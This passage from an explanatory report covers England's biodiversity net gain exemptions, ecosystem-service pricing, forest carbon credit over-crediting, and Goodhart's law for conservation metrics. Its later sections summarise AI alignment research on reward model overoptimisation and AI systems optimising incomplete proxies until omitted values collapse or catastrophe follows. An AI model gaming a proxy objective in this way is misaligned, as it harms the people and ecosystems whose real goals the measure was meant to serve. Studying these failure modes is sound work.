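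Not all the changes weaken the policy. CIEEM reports that the government removed the self-build exemption after feedback that it was difficult to implement and enforce, although many self-build projects will qualify for the new exemption. Letting minor developments buy units off site could also reduce the risk that Rampling and colleagues identified, because off-site habitat has firmer legal backing. The requirement also extends to nationally significant infrastructure projects, such as major roads and power stations, from 2 November 2026, according to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *BNG Update* (2026).

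The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that advises the government on the quality of the analysis behind new regulations, gave the 2026 assessment of the 0.2-hectare exemption its lowest rating, "not fit for purpose". In its 2023 opinion, *Exemptions to biodiversity net gain*, the committee had rated the assessment of the original exemptions fit for purpose. According to CIEEM, the committee said that Defra had not made a case for intervening or explained why the balance between business and the environment had shifted. It also criticised the lack of any review of the original policy for small sites, and called the plan for monitoring the changes weak.

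The timing gave the committee's advice little chance to change anything. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC statement* (2026) records that Defra sent its assessment on 11 June and laid the regulations before Parliament on 13 July, while the committee was still examining the assessment. The regulations were still lawful. UK Parliament lists them under the "made negative" procedure, in which ministers make regulations that stand unless either House votes to annul them. The committee's rating means that the government justified its decision poorly. It doesn't show that the exemption is bad policy or that anyone acted dishonestly.

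Both sides have chosen figures that suit their case. The government forecasts, according to a legal note on Mondaq, that the exemption will release about half of the residential permissions that would otherwise need a net gain, but reduce the habitat units covered by only about 12%. The IES's *Biodiversity Net Gain exemptions* says that earlier plans could have exempted up to 97% of applications. Dickie and colleagues calculate the same 97% for a one-hectare limit, but they also find that the area of approved development that needs a net gain would fall by only about 10% from the first year's level.

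Dickie and colleagues point out that this 10% is misleading because the first year already included many doubtful exemptions. The one-hectare plan would cover about half as much land as a system that exempted only sites up to 0.1 hectares and applied the rules to everyone else. They estimate that the 0.1-hectare system would raise demand for off-site units by 82% from the first year's level. A modest exemption for small sites can therefore be part of a stronger policy, provided the government also deals with the exemptions that large sites claim.

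Developers could also exploit the new limit legally. Readers of Defra's announcement asked whether they could withdraw an application and resubmit it after 6 August to avoid the requirement, and the department told them to seek legal advice or ask their council. The limit also applies to all the land inside the application boundary, including paved areas, so a developer with 0.21 hectares has a reason to redraw the boundary. Dickie and colleagues found no evidence that developers had shrunk their sites to qualify for the earlier exemptions. A cluster of new applications just below 0.2 hectares would suggest that they had started doing so.

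## What happened when nature was valued by the services it provides?

Putting a price on ecosystem services has given some governments and landowners a reason to protect forests and wetlands. But the price depends on what people need, so it can fall to zero while the ecosystem stays the same. Pricing also tends to favour the few species and small areas that provide most of the services. Payments for these services have a mixed record. In a randomised trial in Uganda, they roughly halved the loss of trees, but most of the forest-carbon credits that researchers have checked achieved less than claimed.

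### How to price a service

Economists price pollination by multiplying the extra crop that pollinators produce by what the farmer earns on each tonne. Suppose an orchard next to the builder's meadow yields 20 tonnes of apples a year with wild bees and 16 without them. If apples sell for £500 a tonne and cost £100 a tonne to pick, the bees are worth £1,600 a year (4 tonnes × £400).

Many services produce nothing to sell, so economists have to value them in other ways. According to *Accounting for Nature's Benefits* (Holzman, 2012), they can ask people what they would pay for a view, measure how much that view adds to house prices, or calculate the lowest cost of replacing a service. New York City, for example, paid landowners over $1 billion to keep farm waste out of its water supply, and so avoided spending $6–8 billion on a filtration plant.

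A common mistake is to credit pollinators with the value of the whole crop instead of measuring how much the harvest would change without them. *Putting a Price on Ecosystem Services*, an economist's essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the example of a southeastern blueberry bee, which may pollinate $20 worth of blueberries in her lifetime. If she died, other bees would visit most of the same flowers, so the farmer would lose almost nothing.

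### The coffee farm

The best-known attempt to value nature's services properly took place at Finca Santa Fe, a 1,065-hectare coffee farm in Costa Rica. In *Economic value of tropical forest to coffee production*, Ricketts, Daily and colleagues (2004) examined what the farm gained from bees living in two neighbouring forest patches totalling 157 hectares.

Researchers brushed extra pollen by hand onto the flowers of some branches of coffee plants at three distances from the forest, and left other branches to the bees. Within about 800 metres of the forest, the extra pollen made no improvement, so the bees were already supplying enough. At about 1.5 kilometres, it made the seeds 8.3% heavier and increased the share of flowers that set fruit by 11.5%. Together, these raise the yield by about 20.8% (1.083 × 1.115).

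The researchers then calculated the farm's extra income:

480 hectares of coffee × 3.7 extra fanegas per hectare × $34.75 per fanega = $61,716 a year

The farm earned $34.75 on each fanega (200 litres of coffee berries) after paying for the harvest. The total came to about 7% of the farm's income. The table compares that total with what the same 157 hectares could earn in other ways.

| Use of the forest land | Value per year |
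|---|---|
| Pollinating Finca Santa Fe's coffee | $62,000 |
| Government payment for conserving forest | $6,600 |
| Cattle pasture | $24,000 |
| Sugar cane | $130,000 |

By these figures, someone trying to maximise income from the land would clear the forest for sugar cane but not for cattle. Ricketts and colleagues point out that land still under forest is usually less suitable for farming, and that their figure leaves out the forest's other services and the other coffee farms around it.

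The value depended partly on the farm's earnings per fanega, which had nothing to do with the bees and ranged from $25 to $43 over the four years. With the other figures unchanged, the same bees were worth about $44,000 at the low end of that range and $76,000 at the high end. The result also assumes that only patches of at least about 20 hectares can supply enough bees. If smaller patches can too, much of the coffee would have bees without the two large forests, and the value of those forests falls to $30,000.

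The ecologist Douglas McCauley reported in *Selling out on nature* (2006) that, soon after the study, coffee prices fell and Finca Santa Fe cleared its coffee to plant pineapple, which doesn't need bees. Pollination no longer added to the farm's yield, so the forest's pollination value to the farm fell to zero, even though the forest had not changed.

A defender of pricing can reply that the forest still stored carbon, protected water and supplied bees to neighbouring farms, and that an appraisal covering several services depends less on one farmer's decision. Services can also reinforce each other. Martinez Salinas (2022) reports in *Interacting pest control and pollination services* that keeping both birds and bees away from coffee plants cut the yield by 24.7%, worth $1,066 per hectare, so pricing pollination alone may miss part of what the forest contributes. Counting more services makes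 the total less volatile, but each service still adds to it only if someone wants that service.

Even when the crop stays the same, the pollination that land provides is often worth less than farming it. Olschewski, Tscharntke and colleagues (2006), in *Economic evaluation of pollination services comparing coffee landscapes in Ecuador and Indonesia*, found that farmers would earn more by converting forest to crops than the forest was worth for pollination, even if they were paid to keep it. *Rapid assessment of insect pollination services to inform decision‐making*, a 2022 field test, similarly found that maintaining a protected site cost more than its pollination was worth.

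A more hopeful projection comes from *Optimal restoration for pollination services increases forest cover while doubling agricultural profits* (2023). Restoring forest in well-chosen places could increase forest cover and as much as double farm profits, even after subtracting the crops lost on the restored land. This depends on coffee or another crop that needs pollinators remaining the best use of the surrounding fields.

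### The bees that crops don't need

A manager could also increase the pollination of crops while neglecting most bees. In *Delivery of crop pollination services is an insufficient argument for wild pollinator conservation*, Kleijn, Winfree and colleagues (2015) combined 90 studies covering 1,394 crop fields on five continents. Wild bees contributed an average of $3,251 per hectare to the crops they visited, slightly more than managed honey bees. But about 2% of the bee species in the regions studied made almost 80% of the visits.

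These were mostly common species that cope well with farming. In the four countries with official lists of threatened bees, 44% of species were threatened on average, but threatened species made up only 0.3% of the individual bees seen on crops. Simple measures such as sowing wildflowers and leaving grass strips were associated with 3.2 times as many of the main crop pollinators, but Kleijn and colleagues argue that these measures would do little for threatened species, which usually no longer live nearby.

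Suppose a trustee has money for either a flower strip beside an orchard or a remote heath with a rare bee that never visits apple blossom. If its task is to maximise the value of pollination, it should choose the flower strip, even if it knows all about the rare bee.

The main objection is that rare species provide insurance, since a bee that matters little today may take over if the common ones decline. Some evidence supports this. According to Ecosystem Marketplace's *The Case of the $62,000 Bees*, honey bees became scarcer on the Costa Rican farm during the study, and native bees made up for them near the forest. Kleijn and colleagues also found that most species contributed heavily only in certain years, crops or places. But they point out that many bees can't feed their young on crop pollen, so no change in farming conditions would make them useful to a farmer.

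Farmers may not need wild habitat. Breakthrough Institute's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services*, by the same economist who used the blueberry example, describes a Californian almond company that was spending $10 million a year to rent honey bees. To try a native species instead, the company weeded eight hectares, planted flowers the bees liked, covered the area with netting and controlled the mice and toads that might eat the bees. It also began breeding bees that would not stray. This may be a sensible way to grow almonds, but the netted plot excludes most of what a conservationist would want to find in a meadow.

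### Why a valuable service may protect little land

The same economist argues that when an ecosystem provides a service very well, people don't need much of that ecosystem. If a strip of trees 40 feet wide removes three-quarters of the pollution flowing towards a stream, a second strip behind it removes only three-quarters of what is left, or about 19% of the original amount. After five strips, less than 0.1% remains, so a town that wants clean water has almost no reason to keep a sixth.

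Drug companies' search for useful chemicals in wild species ran into a similar problem. In the early 1990s the American company Merck paid Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute $1 million and promised royalties for access to its collections. Supporters hoped the profits would save rainforests. But with millions of species unstudied, no single hectare of forest was essential to the search. The Breakthrough Institute reports that the deal ended without earning what supporters had hoped, and that Merck gave the collections away in 2011.

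Very large totals have the same problem. In 1997, Robert Costanza and colleagues estimated that the world's ecosystem services were worth $33 trillion a year, nearly twice the world's economic output at the time. They took values from particular places and applied them to similar ecosystems around the world. The figure drew attention to services missing from most accounts, but it can't show what would be lost if a particular marsh disappeared. The economist Michael Toman called it "a serious underestimate of infinity", since people could not live without any ecosystems at all.

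### Forest-carbon credits

Carbon storage is less exposed to local demand, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm to the climate wherever it comes from. A company can buy a carbon credit, which stands for one tonne kept out of the atmosphere, from a project that protects a forest. The project's developer calculates the credits roughly as follows:

credits = (predicted deforestation − actual deforestation) × carbon dioxide stored per hectare

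Suppose a developer predicts that a forest will lose 1,000 hectares in a year, and it loses only 200. At 400 tonnes per hectare, the developer can sell 320,000 credits. If the forest would have lost 300 hectares without the project, the project prevented 40,000 tonnes of emissions and sold credits for eight times that amount. As with avoided-loss offsets, the developer gains from an exaggerated prediction.

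In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (2023), West, Wunder and colleagues tested the predictions for 26 projects in six countries. For each project, they built a "synthetic control" from several unprotected areas, weighted so that their combined deforestation before the project began resembled the project's own. They then estimated the project's effect by comparing deforestation in the two after it began. Most projects had not measurably reduced deforestation. For 18 projects with enough published information, only about 6% of the credits their developers had expected to generate by 2020 corresponded to real reductions.

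Verra, which certifies most of these credits, replied that the controls did not capture the local threats each forest faced. In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023), Mitchard and colleagues argued in more detail that the control areas were poorly matched and that the satellite data were unsuitable for some types of forest. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells forest data to the carbon market, which is a reason to check their argument carefully.

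Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect on forests. In *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, they compared 40 tropical projects with similar land elsewhere and found that deforestation was 47% lower inside the projects during the first five years. A project can reduce deforestation and still be severely over-credited. The project in the example above cut deforestation by a third, from 300 hectares to 200, but sold eight times too many credits. Such credits can harm the climate even when the project helps the forest, because buyers use them to justify emissions that the project did not offset.

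Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) made the broadest estimate in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. They combined 14 studies of 2,346 carbon projects and estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions. The share was 25% for avoided deforestation and 11% for efficient cookstoves. The 2,346 projects account for about a fifth of all credits issued, so the average for the rest could differ.

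Verra has since stopped letting developers produce their own baselines. Under rules it published in late 2023, it assigns them using regional deforestation data and maps of where clearing is most likely. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets quality standards for credits, approved the new method in 2024. The estimates above are evidence that a change was needed, but they concern credits from older methods, so they can't be used to judge whether the new one has worked.

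### Do carbon projects help wildlife?

Many forest-carbon projects also claim to protect biodiversity, and some hold a separate certificate for it, but direct evidence that they protect it is scarce. *REDD+ and biodiversity conservation* (Panfil and Harvey, 2016) reviewed 80 projects and found that the monitoring often did not match the projects' biodiversity goals, which makes it hard to tell whether species benefited.

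Most evaluations use tree cover instead. In Sierra Leone, Malan and colleagues (2024) estimated that a project around the Gola rainforest slowed deforestation by 30%. This probably helped forest animals by preserving their habitat. But hunters can empty a forest of its animals without felling a tree, and the amount of carbon it stores would hardly change. A project that prevents no deforestation might still help wildlife if its patrols reduce hunting.

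### Paying people to keep trees

The strongest evidence that payments can work comes from western Uganda. In *Cash for carbon*, Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017) studied 121 villages and randomly chose 60 where forest owners would be offered about $28 per hectare for each year they left their trees standing. After two years, tree cover had fallen by 4.2% in those villages and by 9.1% in the others.

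The villages that received the offer were chosen at random, so this comparison avoids the self-selection that complicated the Victorian study. Only about a third of eligible owners enrolled, but the researchers compared whole villages, so the result includes owners who turned the offer down. They found no sign that people had moved their clearing to nearby forests. They estimated that delaying the carbon emissions was worth 2.4 times what the programme cost.

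The payments lasted only two years, and the researchers measured trees rather than animals. Even so, the trial shows that modest payments can change what people do where they are clearing forest quickly. It also did not depend on predicting what each owner would have done without payment. Some owners received money for trees they would have kept anyway, which made the programme more expensive, but nobody used those trees to get permission for damage elsewhere.

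National schemes are harder to judge. Costa Rica has paid forest owners since the 1990s for a bundle of four services: watershed protection, carbon storage, landscape beauty and biodiversity. A fuel tax provides much of the money, according to Watershed Markets' *Costa Rica- National Payment for Environmental Services (PES) programme*. The ecologist Gretchen Daily told Holzman that the country had gone from having the world's highest deforestation rate to one of the lowest. But Costa Rica also banned most forest clearing in 1996, so the improvement can't all be credited to the payments.

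China began large payment programmes after a drought in 1997 and floods in 1998. Holzman reports that sediment in the Yellow River fell by 38% between 2000 and 2007. But timber imports rose as domestic logging declined, so some of the damage may have moved to other countries, where an official counting only China's services would miss it.

Payments can also change how people think about conservation. Cinner (2020) warns in *Markets and the crowding out of conservation relevant behaviors* that markets may displace people's sense of civic duty and willingness to act together. For example, villagers who have always protected a spring without pay might stop if a scheme starts paying them and then runs out of money. How often this happens depends on the scheme, and the risk does not justify rejecting the evidence from Uganda.

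### Nature in the national accounts

Some governments are now adding ecosystems to their economic statistics. In 2021 the UN Statistical Commission adopted the System of Environmental-Economic Accounting – Ecosystem Accounting, which sets an international standard for recording the extent and condition of ecosystems and the physical services they supply. The commission gave the chapters on money values the weaker status of principles and recommendations because countries disagreed about them, so a government can follow the standard without pricing anything.

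China has gone further with gross ecosystem product, which adds up the money value of a region's ecosystem services in a year, much as gross domestic product adds up its economic output. Ouyang, Song and colleagues (2020) calculated it for Qinghai, the province where the Yangtze and Yellow rivers rise. Qinghai's gross ecosystem product was larger than its gross domestic product in 2000 and about three-quarters as large in 2015. A poor province with valuable headwaters can use the calculation to argue for support from richer places downstream.

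Some Chinese local governments, such as Lishui in Zhejiang province, use the figure when they assess officials. This gives officials a reason to manage land to raise the figure, but there appears to be no published study of whether they do so or what happens to wildlife if they do. *Coffee, Costa Rica, and Conservation* reports that researchers are helping Costa Rica's central bank and government ministries apply local findings on coffee pollination to the whole country. This could improve planning, but it is too early to say what effect it has had on decisions.

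### Is no price the same as a price of zero?

The best argument for pricing services is that they are usually left out of the accounts otherwise. Finca Santa Fe paid nothing for the bees, and the owners of the forest received nothing for keeping it. *Nature's role in sustaining economic development* calls such benefits hidden subsidies, and cites estimates that forests upstream of some Indonesian farms provide drought protection worth 1–10% of farm incomes. An official who compares a plantation's profit with a forest that has no entry in the accounts will find the plantation more valuable. The economist Pavan Sukhdev said, "We use nature because it's valuable, but we lose it because it's free," though Unmuessig, who quotes him in *The limits of market based environmental protection*, disagrees.

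Pricing the services nature provides can change which land use looks more valuable over large areas. *The costs of saving nature* describes a global model in which the services lost with tropical forest were worth more than the farming that replaced it, except in a few regions. The model relies on values estimated for other places, so it is weak evidence about any one forest. But an official who ignores those services is in effect valuing them at zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

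Two kinds of critic reject this argument. In *On the Economic Value of Ecosystem Services*, the philosopher Mark Sagoff questions whether any service lacks a market price. On this view, a low price may simply mean that a service is plentiful. Other critics accept that services are undervalued but say that usefulness to people is the wrong thing to measure. *The marketing of nature* warns that conservationists who rely on services may neglect rare species, remote places and intact ecosystems, since few people live close enough to benefit from them. It calls the neglect of rare species the night parrot effect, after a rare Australian bird.

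Conservationists have long argued about whether to protect nature for its own sake or for what it does for people, and Tallis (2014) sets out both positions. Those who stress usefulness say that moral appeals alone have failed to stop extinctions. A government has good reason to count nature's benefits to its citizens, because it has to weigh forests against schools and hospitals. A trustee for nature has to look after nature itself. A court would remove a guardian who judged a child's welfare by how much work the child did for the neighbours, even if the guardian measured that work accurately.

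The trustee could still use prices as an argument. It might tell the coffee farmer that the forest adds $62,000 a year to his income, and he might decide to help protect it. When he switches to pineapple, that argument no longer works, but the trustee's duty to the forest does not change. If the trustee's own objective had been the $62,000, it would then have had no reason to object to clearing the trees.

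## Why does a measure fail when it is optimised?

A measure can fail even when everyone uses it honestly, because the option with the highest score is more likely than others to have a score that overstates how well it meets the goal. The tendency of measures to fail when optimised is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who stated a version of it in 1975 when writing about monetary policy.

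Newton (2011), in *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss*, applied the law to the Red List Index, which tracks changes in the extinction risk of whole groups of species. Newton warns that setting a target for the index could affect which species governments help and how experts assess them. For example, a ministry that wanted quick progress might spend its money on a bird that is close to moving into a safer category, and neglect a frog that will stay critically endangered for decades whatever anyone does. Newton presents this as a risk to guard against and doesn't show how often it happens.

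### Four ways to miss the goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

A regressional failure happens because selecting for high scores on an inexact measure also selects for errors that raise the score. If a trustee surveys hundreds of meadows and buys the one with the highest score, it has probably bought a good meadow that the surveyor overrated.

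In an extremal failure, the link between the measure and the goal holds over the usual range but breaks down outside it. Woods with more dead wood may have more beetles, but a trustee that covered the ground with logs would bury the plants. The relationship may have been curved all along in a way nobody could see from ordinary woods, or a different process may take over beyond some threshold.

A causal failure happens when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Bluebells spread slowly, so in England they are often a sign that a wood is centuries old and has the fungi and beetles that depend on old woodland. Planting bluebells in a ten-year-old plantation would raise a measure that counts them, but it wouldn't make the wood older or bring in those fungi and beetles.

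An adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. If an agency pays landowners for every tonne of an invasive plant they remove, some may leave the roots in the ground to sell another crop next year. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one mechanism may not work on another. More careful surveyors would reduce the error in the meadow scores, but the planted bluebells would still mislead them, however accurately they counted.

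### Choosing the best of 1,000 sites

The simplest model of a regressional failure is:

score = true value + error

Suppose a trustee can buy one of 1,000 sites. The sites' true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a site with a true value of 2 is two standard deviations better than average. The measurement errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true values.

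The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring site has an expected score of about 4.6 (3.24 × 1.41). Half the variation in the scores comes from the true values, so a site's true value is on average half its score. The trustee should therefore expect the best-scoring site to have a true value of about 2.3, while the site with the highest true value has an expected value of about 3.2.

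More generally, the share of a high score that reflects true value is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) explains, in a similar model of how people select AI systems by their test results, that this ratio equals the square of the correlation between score and true value. The best score grows slowly with the number of candidates, N, roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N) when N is large.

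| Sites surveyed | Score of the best-scoring site | Its true value | True value of the truly best site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

In this model, surveying more sites keeps widening the gap between score and true value, but it always helps because the true value never falls. The harm comes from treating the score as the true value. If a developer used the best-scoring of the 1,000 sites to justify damage worth 4.6, the exchange would cause an expected net loss of 2.3, even though nobody had lied.

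*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in designing AI agents, describes this as the easiest kind of failure to beat, because the trustee can use Bayesian statistics to discount each score by its unreliability. Halving every score in the example would correct the trustee's expectations but wouldn't change which site it bought. Discounting changes the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose another site scores 3.5 in a careful survey with a quarter of the usual error variance. Its expected true value is 2.8 (3.5 ÷ 1.25), so the trustee should prefer it to the site with a quick score of 4.6, whose expected true value is 2.3. Even then, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, the gap can't be closed completely with an inexact measure.

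### When a few errors are enormous

Large errors are very rare in a normal distribution. An error more than three standard deviations above the average occurs about once in 740 cases, and one more than six above occurs about once in a billion. Large errors are also uncommon in a heavy-tailed distribution, but much less so. Under a power law, which is one kind of heavy-tailed distribution, doubling the size of an error divides its probability by the same factor, however large the error already is.

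Suppose 10,000 sites have true values spread evenly between 0 and 10. Their scores are accurate except at one site in 100, chosen at random, where a typing error has added between 100 and 10,000 points. The trustee buys the sites with the highest scores.

| Sites the trustee buys | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All of them | 5.0 |
| Top 50% by score | 7.5 |
| Top 10% | 9.1 |
| Top 2% | 7.5 |
| Top 1% | 5.0 |

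Being selective helps at first, because most high scores belong to good sites. But mistyped sites make up a tenth of the purchases when the trustee buys the top 10% of sites by score, half when it buys the top 2%, and all of them when it buys the top 1%. At 1%, the trustee does no better than if it had picked sites at random.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a similar result for power-law errors when the true value has an upper limit. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value rises, then falls back to the average for all candidates. In this model, extreme selection is therefore worse than moderate selection, but no worse than choosing at random.

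A high correlation between the measure and the goal gives little protection against this. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of candidates can be harmful. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. If the true values are also heavy-tailed, but less so than the errors, harm may appear only under much stricter selection, at roughly the top one in four million in one of their calculations.

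Choosing the highest-scoring sites can be worse than choosing at random if the largest errors occur at the worst sites. For example, if the owners of badly damaged land were also the most likely to submit wildly inaccurate paperwork, the highest scores would mostly belong to damaged sites. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case of this kind in which the expected true value falls without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of true value. A real site's value can't fall without limit, but a trustee could still end up buying the worst sites.

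Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this work by allowing the error to depend on the true value in two cases. In the first, both follow normal distributions and the true value varies more than the error. The true value then keeps rising as selection becomes stricter, an outcome they call benign. Their formula for the real share of a high score is:

real share = (V + C) ÷ (V + W + 2C)

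Here V is the variance of the true values, W is the variance of the errors and C is the covariance between them, which is negative if better sites tend to have lower errors. If V and W are both 1 and C is 0, the share is one half, as in the example of the 1,000 sites. The share is negative only if C is negative and larger in size than V. In that case, better sites would already have had lower scores before anyone selected on the score, so a survey of ordinary sites could reveal the problem.

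The other case combines heavy-tailed errors with a rule that makes large errors more likely where the true value is low. Strict selection then drives the true value to its minimum. Unexpectedly, the true value falls faster when the errors are less heavy-tailed. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that a trustee judging a measure needs to know where its errors occur as well as how large they are.

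England's habitat score is capped at 24 units per hectare, which limits how far it can overstate any one hectare's value. The area entered in the calculation has no such cap, nor do forecasts of how much forest would have disappeared without protection. Very large errors are therefore more likely in those figures than in a surveyor's judgement of a field's condition.

Acting on a measure can also create new errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what the system has shown them. The measure of the user's satisfaction underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. But the version that scored highest on the measure had a true satisfaction score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple simulation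 is not compelling evidence about real systems. Similar feedback could still affect a conservation scheme, because landowners may manage their fields differently once they learn which features a trustee pays for.

### What the score leaves out

A trustee that manages land, instead of just choosing it, can do harm even when its measurements are correct. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that its designer cares about. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past a certain point the system can raise one only by lowering another.

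Suppose a trustee has £50,000 a year to divide between a nature reserve's vegetation and its insects. The condition of each is the square root of the amount spent on it in thousands of pounds, so each extra pound does less good than the one before. The reserve's value is the sum of the two conditions, but the trustee's score counts only the vegetation.

| Spent on vegetation | Spent on insects | Vegetation (scored) | Insects (unscored) | Value of the reserve |
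|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £49,000 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| £25,000 | £25,000 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| £49,000 | £1,000 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| £50,000 | £0 | 7.1 | 0 | 7.1 |

If the previous manager neglected the vegetation, the score is a good guide at first. Moving money to the plants raises the reserve's value from 8 to 10. Beyond an equal split, moving more money lowers the value, although the score keeps rising. Moving the last £1,000 improves the vegetation by only 0.07 points and harms the insects by a full point. A trustee that maximises only the score will still move it, and the reserve will end up in worse condition than when the trustee took over.

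Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. The trustee can keep raising its score by moving money from insects to plants, so it stops optimising only when no money is left for insects.

That alone doesn't make the outcome bad, because the minimum might be acceptable. In the example, if the law guaranteed the insects £16,000 a year, the reserve's value would rise from 8 to about 9.8. For serious harm, the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and further trade-offs must eventually stop being worthwhile, as they do when each extra pound brings a smaller benefit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that under these conditions, optimising an incomplete objective for long enough will leave the designer worse off than at the start, whichever attributes the objective includes. In their example of a recommendation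 system with four valuable attributes, every possible pair of attributes eventually fails as an objective.

The same reasoning applies to land, water and light. If a manager encourages dense plant cover to raise a score, bees that nest in bare ground have less of it.

However, the model assumes that reducing one attribute never makes another harder to achieve. In nature, attributes often support each other. Many meadow plants need insects to pollinate them, so a trustee trying to maximise the plants would have a reason to keep some insects even if its score didn't count them. It would have no such reason to protect a beetle the plants don't need. The theorem is therefore most useful as a warning about species and features that compete with what the score counts or contribute nothing to it.

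### Rising, then falling

The reserve's value rose and then fell as the trustee pursued its score. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how common this pattern is in reinforcement learning, a way of finding the actions that earn a program the highest numerical reward. They simulated many small worlds, such as grids in which the program has to reach a corner. In each world they chose a true reward at random, then created proxy rewards that differed from it by increasing amounts. They also varied the optimisation pressure, from a program that acts at random to one that always takes the best action according to the proxy.

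The true reward usually either rose throughout or rose and then fell. It fell from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments, which shows that a fall is common but not inevitable. This figure depends on the worlds and rewards the researchers sampled, so it can't be used to estimate how often a habitat metric would fail.

Geometry helps to explain the difference. Suppose a walker's true goal is to go as far north as possible, but someone rewards progress in a direction 60 degrees east of north. Crossing an open field in that direction also takes the walker north. The walker then reaches a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. Following the wall south-east still earns a little more reward, but it takes the walker south, away from the goal. If the rewarded direction had been only 30 degrees east of north, the walker would have turned north-west at the wall and kept moving north.

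In Karwowski and colleagues' version, the field is everything the program could do, and the walls are the limits of what is possible. One wall for the trustee is its budget. While it has unspent money, it can help the plants without hurting the insects, but once the money is gone, it can raise the score only by taking money from the insects. More optimisation pressure makes a fall more likely because it pushes the program further along the walls, while a proxy closer to the true goal makes a fall less likely.

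*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had earlier examined the same pattern in language models. The researchers used a "gold standard" score to represent the true quality of an answer and trained another program to imitate it. According to Karwowski and colleagues, optimising the imitation first raised and then lowered the gold-standard score, and the fall was smaller when the imitating program was larger or had more training data. The 2022 paper warns against extrapolating these results to more capable systems. The models tested were not powerful enough to manipulate the score deliberately, so the results might not hold for systems that are.

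### When optimising a measure does no harm

The same theory identifies several situations in which pursuing a measure is safe or even useful. If the errors are light-tailed and the measure rises with the goal, stricter selection keeps improving the true value. These conditions may hold for a trustee choosing among ordinary meadows with a reasonably accurate score. The meadows it buys will be worse than their scores suggest, but still better than average.

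Weak optimisation can be safe even when strong optimisation isn't. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this for an agent whose designer can convey only a limited amount of information about the true goal. A sufficiently capable agent that pursues the resulting proxy causes a catastrophe, but under certain conditions a sufficiently constrained agent can improve on the status quo by pursuing a suitable proxy. A program that searches a million housing layouts for the highest habitat score is a much stronger optimiser than a planner who compares three, and is more likely to find a layout that scores well because of an error in the metric.

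A measure is also safe if it covers everything that matters, or if pursuing it can't affect what it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the omitted attributes stay constant, a designer can choose a proxy that increases only when there is a real improvement. If a donor gives the trustee extra money for vegetation, and spending it doesn't affect the insects, a higher vegetation score means the reserve as a whole is better. This is harder to arrange in a real ecosystem, where changing the plants usually affects the animals living among them. The survey results for birds and insects also make it unclear whether England's metric covers everything that matters.

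Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that such favourable conditions are too narrow to rely on. They consider it plausible that strong optimisation of general-purpose AI systems leads to harm by default. Even if the objective were perfect, a system trained with limited data and computing power would learn to pursue it only approximately. They add that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm.

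Their claim about the default is a judgement about which mathematical assumptions are realistic, and nobody has measured how often they hold. The simulations by Karwowski and colleagues suggest that harm is far from universal, but the simulated worlds were tiny compared with a river catchment. For a trustee, the more serious problem is that the turning point is hard to find. Ecologists can estimate how well habitat scores match wildlife surveys on existing land. But a trustee that optimises strongly would create or seek out unusual places, where those surveys are least informative.

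## What AI advocates for nature exist, and what do they pursue?

Most AI systems built to speak or act for nature give advice, and a person makes the decision. The one most like a trustee is a 2024 pilot in Rwanda, in which a company set up accounts for a family of gorillas and used a language model to infer their needs. Others include a chatbot that speaks for an estuary and a program that chooses land to protect.

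A useful way to compare such systems is by the rights they hold. *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (Scheuermann and Aristidou, 2024) separates the right to voice, which lets a system offer analysis and proposals, from the right to decide, which lets it vote or allocate resources. A system with only the right to voice is a consultant, and one with only the right to decide is an optimizer, such as a program that divides a conservation budget according to fixed ecological metrics. A collaborator, such as an AI member of a wildlife board that proposes measures and votes on them, has both rights, which an autonomous trustee would also need.

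### Gorillas with digital wallets

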